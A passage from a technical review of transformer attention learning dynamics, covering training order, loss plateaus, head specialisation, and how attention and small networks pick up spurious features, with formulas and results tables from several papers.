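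(2 − w̄) γᵢ (wᵢ − w̄).

Strings without i contribute nothing because γᵢ is zero there. Summing this expression over all symbols i adds up d training problems, each with its own target. The γᵢ sum to 1 and the wᵢγᵢ sum to w̄, so the total is (2 − w̄)(w̄ − w̄) = 0. If the step raises the target's score in some of these problems, it must lower the score in others.

For example, suppose w starts at 0.5 for half of the symbols and at −0.5 for the other half. The average w̄ always lies between these two values, so the score of s rises if s belongs to the first half and falls if it belongs to the second. Whether the target's score rises or falls depends only on the starting value of w, which was chosen without knowledge of s. If w starts with the same value for every symbol, wᵢ − w̄ is zero and attention doesn't move.

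After a step in the wrong direction, the score of s is no higher than the average score. The output weights then have the same problem as before, because s gets very little attention in long strings.

The constant in the proof is only 1/6912, while a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1/2, so the theorem alone does not rule out a fairly good classifier. The simulations show a larger effect. With 50 symbols, taking one misdirected attention step before training the output weights gave 76% accuracy on new strings, compared with 86% when attention stayed at its starting point and only the output weights were trained.

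### Output, attention, output

The opposite order occurs when all weights start at zero. The output is then −1 for every string, so strings without s are already correct and only strings with s contribute to the first step on w. This step adds the average composition of those strings to w. On average, s makes up 2/d of their symbols, about twice the share of any other symbol. For d = 50, s makes up 4% and each other symbol just under 2%. After the first step, the output weight for s is therefore about twice as large as the others.

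The second step moves q. All symbols other than s now have the same output weight, so the change in the score of s is proportional to

(w_s − w_other) × the average of (y − f) γ_s (1 − γ_s).

This is positive for every s as long as the first step was smaller than (d − 1)/2, a bound that keeps the outputs from overshooting. The factor γ_s(1 − γ_s) plays the same role as ζ(1 − ζ) in the covariance rule. The scores of the other symbols fall by the same amount. A third phase of ordinary gradient descent then brings the output weight of s close to 2 and those of the other symbols close to 0.

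By Theorem 2, these three phases bring the loss below any ε between 0 and 1, for every target s and every alphabet of at least three symbols. The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all possible strings, and a very large step size for the single attention step. For 50 symbols and ε = 0.01, it requires a step size above 20,000, though 1,000 in the same units was enough in the experiments.

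With real samples, on the order of d ln d examples suffice for the first two phases, and the third needs about (ln d)/ε new ones. The d ln d term comes from the first step, which has to distinguish a share of 2/d from shares of about 1/d for all symbols at once. Han and Ghoshdastidar don't know whether fewer examples would be enough.

The theorems don't cover ordinary training, which updates both vectors at every step, but in simulations it followed the same order. The output weight of s separated from the others first. The gap in attention between s and the other symbols then passed 0.1 at step 31 and reached 0.9 at step 127.

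### Tests on other tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the training orders on five more tasks. In OR, a string is positive if it contains at least one of two unknown symbols, and in AND it must contain both. In "even pairs", strings of a's and b's are positive if the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times. In the bigram task, the model gets a query token and must output the token that followed it earlier in the text. The last task is the single-location regression of Marion and colleagues. The table gives averages over 50 random starting points. All rows show test accuracy except the last, which shows test loss (lower is better).

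| Task | Both at once | Output, attention, output | Attention, output | Output only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| OR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AND | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Even pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Bigram | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Single location (loss) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

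The three-phase order matches ordinary training on every task except AND. The result for even pairs is weak evidence about generalisation, because the training and test sets both consist of all 2,046 strings of up to ten letters.

A single head cannot solve AND, so the model for this task has four heads. The attention phase took 1,250 steps instead of one. Attention-only training did as well as the three-phase order on this task. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some head may favour one of the two target symbols from the start, so its attention gets a useful gradient without a first step on the output. If all weights start at zero, the four heads stay identical and accuracy is only 68%. In the three-phase runs from random starting points, one head usually settled on one target symbol, but the second target often got little more attention than the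 irrelevant symbols. Training both layers together was the only method that reliably divided the two target symbols between heads.

This limits how far the impossibility results carry over to language models, which have many heads per layer. With enough heads, random output weights could give some of them a helpful direction. How many heads this takes is an open question.

### How long the delay lasts

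Attention often stays flat for most of training and then changes within a few steps, which the order alone doesn't explain. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this pattern in a model that reduces to two numbers.

Zucchet and colleagues study a task in which each input has T tokens, and each token has d random entries with variance 1/d. The correct answer is W⋆ times the last token, where W⋆ is a fixed matrix with columns of length 1, so the other T − 1 tokens are irrelevant. The model learns a matrix W of output weights and one score for each position, which doesn't depend on the token's content. All parameters start at zero and are trained on the exact average loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The scores of the irrelevant positions then stay equal, and W stays a multiple of W⋆.

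This leaves the gap Δ between the score of the last position and the other scores, and the projection coefficient w of W on W⋆, which is now a single number with a correct final value of √d. The attention weight on the last token is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ)). The two numbers change over time according to

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1)),

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ].

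In both equations, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the random content of the other tokens. Every term in the equation for Δ contains w, so the score gap cannot change while w is zero. At the start α is only 1/T, so w grows slowly too, at a rate of λ = 1/(√d·T). For small t, w is about λt and Δ is about (λt)²/2. When w reaches 0.1, Δ is still only 0.005.

Growth then accelerates, because a larger w gives attention a stronger gradient, and more attention on the relevant token gives w a stronger gradient. While α is small, it is roughly e^Δ/T. Without the noise terms, the equations become dw/dt = λe^Δ and dΔ/dt = λe^Δw. Dividing the first by the second and integrating gives w² = 2Δ, and the time needed to reach a given Δ is √(π/2)·erf(√Δ)/λ. Since erf never exceeds 1, this time is at most about 1.25·√d·T, which is roughly how long the plateau lasts.

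With 512 tokens, attention on the relevant token starts at 0.2%. By this formula, it reaches only 0.4% after 76% of the plateau and 2% after 97%. Nearly all of the change happens in the last few per cent of the plateau. For d = 64, w is then about 2.1, roughly a quarter of its final value, so the output weights are well ahead of attention.

Zucchet and colleagues instead approximate the equations by their linear part near the starting point. This gives (√d·T/2)·ln(2ε√d·T) as the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε. In their simulations of the two-number model, the plateau length was proportional to about T^0.99·d^0.49, which is close to √d·T and shows little sign of the extra logarithmic factor.

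After the jump, w rises above √d and later comes back down, because a larger output weight compensates while attention on the relevant token is below 1. Han and Ghoshdastidar saw the same overshoot when they trained both layers at once. A large projection coefficient in the output weights can therefore be a sign that attention is still incomplete.

The plateau also occurs in a more standard model. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on a version of the task where the relevant position varied and an extra feature marked it. They used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent on random batches was much slower. With Adam, the plateau length was proportional to T^0.80·d^1.29, so doubling the sequence length T made it about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the dimension d made it about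 2.5 times as long. The toy model correctly predicts that the plateau lengthens with T and d, but its exponents differ from the ones measured here.

### Repetition shortens the plateau

If the relevant token appears B times in each input instead of once, the initial attention on it is B times as high. The plateau shortens by a factor of about B, both in the theory and in simulations of the two-number model.

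The other kind of repetition works across examples. With probability p, the relevant token is one particular vector, the same in every such example. The output weights then learn this one direction faster than the others. That is enough to start moving attention to the right position, and the remaining directions benefit because their tokens now get more attention as well. The plateau length is proportional to

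√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

For d = 64, repeating the token in 10% of examples shortens the plateau by 17%, and repeating it in 30% shortens it by 60%. The effect also appears on test data without the repeated token, but it is temporary. In the long run, repetition slows training because directions that appear less often take longer to learn.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall. The model receives a list of key-value pairs and then a key, and must output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with two attention layers, both of which focus on very few tokens. The two layers learned their patterns at the same time, and accuracy rose in one jump. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the plateau grows so steeply because each layer's learning depends on the other's progress, but they didn't test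 this.

Repeating the key within the text made the jump happen up to four times earlier, and using some keys more often across examples made it happen up to twice as early. But too much repetition led to rules that don't generalise. If the key appears several times in the list, picking the most frequent value often gives the right answer in training, but it doesn't help when every key occurs once.

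### Several patterns, one after another

The early equations also suggest what happens when positions contribute unequally to the answer. Suppose the token at position k contributes with strength mₖ. At equal attention, the projection of the output weights on its feature grows at a rate proportional to mₖ. The token's score grows at a rate proportional to mₖ times this projection, so early on the score is proportional to mₖ²t². A position with twice the strength has four times the score, and the softmax then shifts attention from the weaker position to the stronger one.

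Feature frequency can have a similar effect. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) showed that a one-layer softmax model trained on features of unequal frequency learns to answer questions about the common feature first and about the rare ones later.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) examines what several heads do in this situation. In the main experiment, the next token depends on the previous twelve tokens, divided into three groups of four. Each group has its own matrix, which turns the group's tokens into scores for the next token. The matrix is largest for the most recent group and smallest for the most distant. A one-layer transformer with three heads could give each group its own head from the start.

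At training step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed where they were. By step 1,000, each head attended to a different group. When all three matrices were the same size, the model learned in only two stages. Small random differences decided which group it learned first, and it then learned the other two together. When all the attention parameters started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first group, much like the AND model that started from zero.

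Yüksel and colleagues prove their results for a regression version with one position per group. They assume uncorrelated tokens, perpendicular matrices of different sizes, and gradient flow on the exact average loss. If all heads start out identical and favour the strongest feature at least slightly, they all converge to this feature and share its output weights equally (Theorem 1). Heads that start out nearly identical stay close to this path for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the initial differences (Theorem 2).

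A further theorem shows that once one head has moved slightly towards the second feature, it ends up with exactly that feature. The theorem assumes that the output weights of the remaining heads adjust instantly. It doesn't prove that every random starting point leads to such a move.

During the move, the departing head's output weights pick up the second feature while its attention is still on the first position. This adds an unwanted term to the prediction, which the heads that stay behind cancel by learning the same feature with a negative sign. Yüksel and colleagues found these negative components in their simplified transformer too. Measuring one head's projection coefficients at this stage could mislead a researcher about what the layer computes, because part of the head's contribution cancels when the heads are summed. The negative components fade once the departing head has left the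 first position.

The model also completed fewer stages when the training set was smaller. With 600 training examples, it attended mainly to the first two groups and gave little weight to the third, even after its output weights had begun to fit noise in the training data. If training stops early enough, the predictor uses only the strongest groups.

### Frequent tokens first

In these experiments, the strongest position was also a useful one. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where attention first depends on how common a token is. In the paper's data, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ, and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution with one frequent token and many rare ones. The one-layer transformer also has to learn its embeddings, which were given in all the models above. All weights start at small random values of size ε.

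In the first stage, the embeddings of all tokens line up along a single direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The output weights line up similarly. The query and key matrices barely change, because their gradient is zero when all weights are zero. The model then predicts the overall token frequencies, whatever the current token is.

At this point, small changes to the embeddings and output weights no longer reduce the loss, but small changes to the query and key matrices still do. Chen and colleagues prove that these matrices grow like e^(ct), with c proportional to λ. If the current token carried no information about the next one, λ would be zero and attention would not grow at this stage. Starting from size ε, the matrices take a time of about ln(1/ε)/c to have a noticeable effect, so there is another plateau followed by a rapid change.

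All embeddings lie along one direction, so attention can distinguish tokens only by frequency. As the query and key matrices grow, every token attends more and more to the frequent token. This is the "focus" in the paper's title. This pattern is wrong for a rare token, because the best prediction depends on the rare token itself.

The next stage weakens this preference. The changes in attention push the embedding of the frequent token and those of the rare tokens in opposite directions, and attention spreads out again. The model still cannot distinguish the rare tokens from one another. If they are all equally rare, training stalls here, because a new embedding direction opens up only if their frequencies differ at least slightly. The cycle then starts again. Chen and colleagues report the same stages on text from Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, although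 their proofs cover only the artificial data. An attention pattern found partway through training may therefore be temporary, even if it is clear and strong.

### What depends on the random start

In language models, the time of the jump varies from one training run to the next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten runs per size with different random seeds.

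One test asked the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs solved it by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among runs of the same size. The probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. These tests used single prompts because the jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts, so averaging over them would blur it.

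To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention weights from the first checkpoint that solved the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, leaving all other weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer when inserted alone, then inserted the top 16 together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could already turn the right tokens into the right answer if something else supplied the attention pattern, as expected if output weights learn first. But the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, so we can't tell from this test how long the rest of the network had been ready.

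The researchers then trained small transformers on a task with a known correct pattern. The input is 16 random bits, and each of 16 output bits shows whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The loss fell in separate jumps, and with each jump the model learned which three input bits determined one output bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. All output bits are equally hard, so the order could not be fixed by differences in strength like those in the experiment of Yüksel and colleagues.

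This task also removes the early signal that output weights had in the symbol task. Whether three random bits sum to an odd number is uncorrelated with any one of them, so no single input token helps predict the answer before attention has found the right combination. With 32 input bits, the model could learn patterns with very few or very many relevant bits, but not patterns in between. A pattern that includes almost all the bits needs nearly equal attention, which the model already has at the start of training.

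Baherwani and colleagues supplied the correct attention pattern by adding a constant to the attention scores of the right tokens, an intervention that Gopalani and Hu had proposed in 2025. The model then learned the task almost at once, without plateaus. They repeated this with cellular automata, where each new cell depends on the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress without the intervention but learned immediately with it.

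## Distinctive, common and spurious tokens

In most of the models so far, a token either helped to predict the answer or was noise. Words in real text don't fit neatly into these two groups. "The" occurs in almost every passage, "goalkeeper" mostly in passages about football, and a newspaper's name may occur with favourable film reviews only because of how the data was collected. The theory explains fairly well why attention moves from words like "the" to words like "goalkeeper". Spurious tokens like the newspaper's name are a harder case because they recur with the same label, so more data from the same source doesn't average them away as it would random noise.

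### Tokens that go with one continuation

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, studied a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token. In their data, each next token n determines the last token of the context, which supplies the query, and the probability P(l|n) of each token l in the context. Several next tokens share a last token, so the model needs the rest of the context to distinguish them. A context token is "distinct" if it occurs with only one next token, and "common" if it occurs with several.

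The analysis makes strong assumptions. Tokens carry no information about their position, and each text is so long that a token's share of it equals its probability. The contexts of different next tokens overlap only weakly. The output weights learn much faster than attention. Later studies derived this order from the training equations or observed it in simulations. The model trains one score for each pair of query and context token, without separate embeddings or query and key matrices. All weights start at zero.

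For a given query, let z_l be the score of token l. The copies of l in a text together receive attention proportional to P(l|n)·exp(z_l), so a frequent token has a large share from the start. By Theorem 2, the score of every distinct token then rises during training. If there is only one common token and at least one next token has a distinct token, the common token's score falls. With several common tokens, the conditions for their scores to fall are more complicated.

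The signs follow from a short formula. The model rescales the attention totals for each next token to a vector f_n of length 1, with one entry f_nl for each token l. If there are two next tokens, n and n′, the contexts of n change the score of l, up to a positive factor, by

f_nl · [f_nl (f_n·f_n′) − f_n′l].

A distinct token of n never occurs with n′, so the last term is zero and the score rises. If n and n′ share only one token l, then f_n·f_n′ equals f_nl · f_n′l, and the formula becomes f_nl · f_n′l · (f_nl² − 1), which is negative.

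Suppose each of the two contexts consists of 20% "the", 60% one distinct word and 20% another distinct word. At the start of training, the scores of the three words change in the ratio −20 : 9 : 1. "The" and the rarer distinct word are equally frequent in each context, but "the" loses attention because it occurs in both. The more frequent distinct word's score rises nine times as fast as the rarer one's because the rate depends on the square of the frequency.

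The common token's score falls even if the token occurs nine times as often with n as with n′. Suppose the next token after a film review is either "good" or "bad". The newspaper's name is a common token if it can occur in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. It loses attention if it is the only common token and some other words occur with only one verdict. But if the training set happens to contain no unfavourable reviews from that newspaper, the name is a distinct token and gains attention. Tian and colleagues point out that larger datasets help because a token that is distinct in a small dataset may be common in a larger one.

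### Why the pattern nearly freezes

Theorem 3 compares two distinct tokens that go with the same next token. If r is the ratio of the stronger token's attention total to the weaker's, then r² − 1 grows by a factor of exp(2z), where z is the rise in the stronger token's score. In the example, r starts at 3 and reaches about 4.8 when the stronger word's score has risen by 0.5. Attention therefore drops the rarest distinct tokens first. If two distinct tokens are about equally frequent, small differences in their starting scores can decide which one gets more attention. Tian and colleagues suggest that this makes several heads useful, since each head starts from different scores and can end up attending to different tokens.

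Two changes keep a single token from quickly taking all the attention. The output layer makes better predictions, so the errors that drive learning shrink. The common token also loses attention, which reduces the overlap f_n·f_n′, and the scores of distinct tokens rise only while there is some overlap. After roughly 2K·ln(M)/η steps, where K is the number of next tokens, M the number of token types and η the step size of the output layer, the strongest token's lead grows only logarithmically with time. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5, this happens after about 280 steps. Attention then moves so slowly that the pattern looks fixed, which is the "snap" in the paper's title.

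A larger step size for the output layer makes the snap happen earlier and leaves attention spread over more tokens. This result is more an estimate than a proof for the full model, because Theorem 4 starts from a simplified equation with one common token, one query and constant rescaling factors.

In an experiment with two next tokens and 30 token types, gradient descent concentrated attention on the most frequent distinct tokens, as predicted. Attention was less concentrated when the step size for the output layer was ten times larger. When Tian and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, attention concentrated on different sets of distinct tokens depending on the step sizes, which the theory doesn't explain. They also trained transformers with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then almost stopped changing, although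 the learning rate stayed the same.

The early loss of attention on common tokens depends on the assumption that the model can tell all tokens apart from the start. In Chen and colleagues' model, which also has to learn its embeddings, the most frequent token gains attention at first.

### Adding a feed-forward layer

*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) revised this model later the same year. It added a nonlinear feed-forward layer and a residual connection, which passes on the query token's own embedding alongside the attended tokens. It also dropped the assumption that attention learns much more slowly than the layer above it, and instead assumed that the average gradients from higher layers stay constant during training.

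Their central result relates the attention scores to the feed-forward weights. The relation is simplest for a variant of attention that raises e to the power of each score but divides by a constant instead of the sum. In this variant, if all weights start at zero, the score of token l is half the sum of the squared weights that connect l to the hidden units. With one hidden unit, Zucchet and colleagues' two-number model follows the same relation early in training. For softmax attention, the formula has a correction term and needs further assumptions.

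With a single linear hidden unit, the weight of token l grows according to

dv_l/dt = D_l · exp(v_l²/2).

D_l is the strength of the token's association with the label multiplied by the token's frequency. Integrating shows that erf(v_l/√2)/D_l is the same for every token at any given time. (The paper prints v_l/2 inside the erf, but its differential equation gives v_l/√2.) Since erf cannot exceed 1, the weight of the token with the largest D grows without limit while the others approach finite limits.

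*Scan and Snap* sorts tokens into two classes, whereas D is a continuous scale on which a spurious token can rank above a distinctive one. Suppose the newspaper's name makes up 9 of every 1,000 words in favourable reviews and 1 of every 1,000 in unfavourable ones, while "masterpiece" makes up 5 of every 1,000 in favourable reviews and never occurs in unfavourable ones. If both kinds of review are equally common and have gradients of +1 and −1, D is 0.004 for the name and 0.0025 for "masterpiece". The name's weight grows without limit, while the weight of "masterpiece" stops at 0.89, which multiplies its share of attention by only about 1.5 before normalisation.

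In the earlier model, the name could lose attention with the same frequencies. The two models rescale the attended tokens differently. The later one also holds the gradients constant, whereas in real training the errors shrink as predictions improve. So neither result establishes what would happen to the name in an ordinary transformer.

With a nonlinear hidden unit, each weight instead approaches a finite target, which is larger for tokens that occur more often with the query. Near the targets, the remaining gap for a token with target μ closes at a rate proportional to exp(μ²/2). Attention first concentrates on the tokens with large targets, then spreads out again as the other tokens' weights approach their targets. The delay is moderate in the case the paper solves, because the targets form a vector of length 1 and the rates differ by a factor of at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65. When the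 fastest token has 1% of its gap left, the slowest has at most about 6%.

One-layer transformers trained on WikiText showed this pattern of sparse and then denser attention. At high learning rates, attention stayed extremely sparse, as in the earlier paper. The runs that followed the predicted pattern had the lowest validation losses. The pattern was less pronounced in published checkpoints of the language models OPT and Pythia.

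### A tree of hidden causes

*JoMA* uses the delay to explain how several layers could learn a hierarchy of concepts. The data come from a tree with the label at the top. The label influences broad hidden causes, these influence narrower ones, and the narrowest determine which tokens occur. If each cause is rarely active and states pass down the tree almost without error, the probability that one token occurs when another does is about 1 − H/L, where L is the depth of the tree and H is the number of levels from the tokens up to their lowest shared cause. In a tree of depth 4, this gives 0.75 for two tokens with the same direct cause and 0.25 for two whose lowest shared cause is three levels up.

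For example, football might be the shared cause of "goalkeeper" and "penalty", politics the shared cause of "senator" and "ballot", and newspaper the broader cause of all four. The lowest attention layer links "goalkeeper" with "penalty" first because they occur together most often. Hidden units then come to represent football and politics. These two causes occur together more often than the words "goalkeeper" and "senator", so the next layer can link them. The lowest layer would eventually link "goalkeeper" and "senator" directly, but it learns this weak association so slowly that the higher layer accounts for it first. According to the paper, this is how lower layers avoid learning spurious co-occurrences.

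The argument is qualitative, and no theorem in the paper covers several layers that learn together. The paper uses "spurious" for words that occur together only through a distant shared cause. But a watermark on most pictures of one class occurs with that class very often, so by the same reasoning a low layer would learn it early.

Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on data from such trees to test whether hidden units represent the causes. For each hidden cause, they looked for the unit whose activation correlated best with it. The average correlation was between 0.94 and 1 at the lowest level. At the next level, it was 0.81 in a simple tree and 0.55 in a more complicated one. Picking the best of many units raises these figures somewhat by chance. As with probes, the correlations also don't show that the model uses the units.

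### Relevant patches in images

In images, the informative and misleading parts often occupy different patches, which makes them easier to separate in a model. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a self-attention layer followed by a two-layer network, trained to sort images into two classes. Each patch is a slightly noisy copy of one of M patterns. The label depends on which of two particular patterns appears in more patches. Patches with the more frequent of the two are "label-relevant", those with the less frequent one are "confusion" patches, and all others have no effect on the label.

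Let α be the average share of label-relevant patches. Theorem 1 states that stochastic gradient descent reaches zero test loss with probability at least 0.99 if the number of training examples exceeds a multiple of 1/α². If training leaves the query-key weights at their starting values, the bound is a multiple of 1/α⁴ instead. When α falls from 40% to 10%, the first bound grows 16-fold and the second 256-fold. These figures ignore noise and errors in the initial model. The exact bound for trained attention accounts for both by subtracting a term from α before squaring, so it can be very large even when α is moderate.

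Both bounds are sufficient conditions, and fewer examples might be enough, so the proofs alone don't establish that training attention helps. Li and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they derived both bounds with the same method. In their simulations with five patterns, the number of examples needed was close to proportional to 1/α² with trained attention and to 1/α⁴ without it.

The theorem also requires a good initial model. The initial value, query and key matrices must map the patterns to nearly perpendicular vectors, and the query and key vectors of each label-determining pattern must nearly coincide. So patches with the same label-determining pattern already attend to each other when training begins. This resembles fine-tuning a pretrained model more than training one from scratch. The relevant patches must also outnumber the confusion patches by a margin that depends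 on the initial errors. With noiseless patches and initial errors of 0.1 for the value vectors and 0.2 for the queries and keys, there must be at least 36% more relevant patches than confusion patches.

Proposition 2 describes how attention becomes sparse. The total attention on relevant patches approaches a value just below 1, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Training lengthens the query and key vectors of the relevant patterns and leaves those of the other patterns almost unchanged. The scores between relevant patches therefore grow, and the softmax assigns less attention to the other patches.

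### Removing the background

The bound suggests that removing irrelevant patches should reduce the number of training examples needed, because it raises α. In simulations, removing patches at random didn't help, but removing irrelevant or very noisy ones lowered the test loss.

For a test on photographs, Li and colleagues pasted small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of ten object classes, onto backgrounds of plants. About 66% of the patches then belonged to the object. They used a five-block vision transformer pretrained on a related dataset. Removing more of the background and adding more training images each raised the test accuracy.

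They then made the background a spurious cue in a task to distinguish birds from aeroplanes. In the training set, 90% of the birds and 10% of the aeroplanes had a plant background, and the other images had a blank one. In the test set, half of each class had a plant background. Accuracy again rose as the researchers removed more background patches, and it was higher when they started from the better of two pretrained models.

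This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spurious correlation. Removing the background had already helped when the background was unrelated to the label, so some of the gain may come from having fewer irrelevant patches. The researchers also knew which patches were background. Methods that remove the patches with the least attention would keep the plants if the model had learned to attend to them. The theorem doesn't show whether it would, because the bound has no term for how strongly an irrelevant pattern correlates with the label.

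### When the spurious feature is easier to learn

The most precise results on this question come from networks without attention. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label equals the core feature, which is the product of c particular bits. The spurious feature is the product of s other bits, where s is smaller than c, and it matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

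A product of fewer bits is easier to learn because its initial gradient is larger. By the paper's calculation, the spurious feature's gradient is about (2λ − 1)·n^((c−s)/2) times the core feature's, where s and c are the numbers of bits in the spurious and core features. With s = 4 and c = 10, the power of n is n³. A correlation of λ = 0.9 reduces this by only a fifth, so the spurious feature is learned first even though it is wrong in a tenth of the examples.

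Qiu and colleagues then calculate how the learned spurious feature affects the core feature. They assume that one part of the network already makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, and that the rest still has an output close to zero. The network then gives a probability of λ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. A fraction λ of the examples agree with it and have an error of 1 − λ, while the remaining 1 − λ have an error of λ. Each group therefore contributes a total weight of λ(1 − λ) to the gradient. The spurious feature has the right sign in one group and the wrong sign in the other, so its contributions cancel. This leaves a gradient towards the core feature with a weight of 2λ(1 − λ). Without a spurious correlation, every error would be 1/2 at this stage, and so would the total weight. The core gradient is therefore smaller by a factor of

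4λ(1 − λ).

For λ = 0.9 this is 0.36. It is a ratio between gradients at one moment, so it doesn't mean that training as a whole takes 1/0.36 times as long. The ratio partly recovers as the core feature gets stronger. The table gives values computed from the paper's formulas. The last two columns show the spurious part's best contribution to the output, which the logistic function converts into a probability.

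| λ | Core gradient at first | Core gradient, core well learned | Spurious output at first | Spurious output, core well learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

As the core feature becomes infinitely strong, the best spurious output falls to half its initial value, not to zero as the paper states. This value comes from minimising the paper's loss formula for a large, fixed core output, as in the last column. So even a network that has learned the core feature very well still lowers its training loss by using the spurious one. This doesn't cause wrong answers on the paper's data once the core output exceeds the spurious output, but it could on new data in which the core feature is harder to detect.

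In experiments with a constant supply of new examples, networks eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99. The time this took barely changed with λ up to a threshold, then rose steeply. With limited data, the slower learning led to worse final performance. The hidden units divided into two groups, one for each feature, and at high λ the spurious group persisted after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved the predictions, mainly by reducing the output weights of the spurious group. A network can therefore learn the core feature and still give the wrong answer because of its output weights.

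Some remedies for spurious correlations rely on the model learning the spurious feature first. They train a model briefly, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give these more weight in a second round of training. This approach identified the right examples when one feature was a product of few bits and the other a product of many. It worked poorly for another family of functions, whose simple parts help networks learn the harder parts, because the networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time.

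Qiu and colleagues don't prove that training reaches the split they assume. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows a two-layer network, again without attention, through all of training on the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two particular bits are equal. Both layers train together on small batches of new examples. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature suppresses learning of the true one, even with as much data as learning XOR alone requires. LaBonte and Muthukumar also prove that the network retains the spurious feature and splits into separate subnetworks for the two features, as in the earlier experiments.

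### What carries over to attention

The derivation of 4λ(1 − λ) uses the logistic loss and the assumed split, but not the form of the rest of the network. So if another part of the model had already learned the spurious feature, the same factor would apply to the gradient of an attention head whose output is still close to zero.

A single head might do worse, because with softmax, more attention to the spurious feature leaves less for the core feature. Suppose an input has four tokens, one with the core feature and one with the spurious feature, and the spurious token's score is 3 higher than each of the others. The spurious token then gets 87% of the attention, and the core token gets 4% instead of the 25% it would get with equal attention. The gradient on the output weight for the core feature is proportional to this share, so it is multiplied by a further 0.17. For λ = 0.9, that leaves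 about 6% of the gradient that the core feature would have with equal attention and no spurious correlation.

This calculation covers only one moment in training. Later updates could move attention back to the core token, as in the four-token example at the beginning. With several heads, a different head might specialise in each feature, much like the two groups of hidden units.

### Spurious patches in trained vision transformers

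*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly trained models rely on patches outside the main object. The researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object, and a standard vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell.

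They computed two indices from these drops. The average index divides the mean effect of the patches outside the box by the mean effect of those inside. The maximum index divides the largest effect outside by the largest effect inside. A value above 1 means the patches outside the box have more influence.

The researchers compared three models with the same architecture. One learned from labelled images. DINO and MAE learned without labels, DINO by training one network to match the output of another and MAE by reconstructing missing parts of images. The researchers left out images in which the box covers almost the whole image. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model misclassified each of the other 12,458.

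| Model | Average, all correct | Maximum, all correct | Average, some wrong | Maximum, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

On images that all models got right, DINO relied much less on the surroundings than the supervised model and MAE did, so the training method matters even when the architecture is the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious features when they classify an image correctly. The maximum index supports this overall, but for the supervised model and MAE the average index is higher on the images that all models got right. The increase in the maximum index on the other images comes mostly from those with small objects. For objects that cover 40 patches or fewer, the supervised model's maximum index was 0.88 on the images all models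 got right and 1.63 on the others.

Among correctly classified images, the highest values were for space bars, ice hockey pucks and ping-pong balls. These objects may fill only one patch, and the models apparently recognise them from their surroundings. In sports pictures, the influential patches often showed a person instead of the ball, and in some other pictures they showed a watermark.

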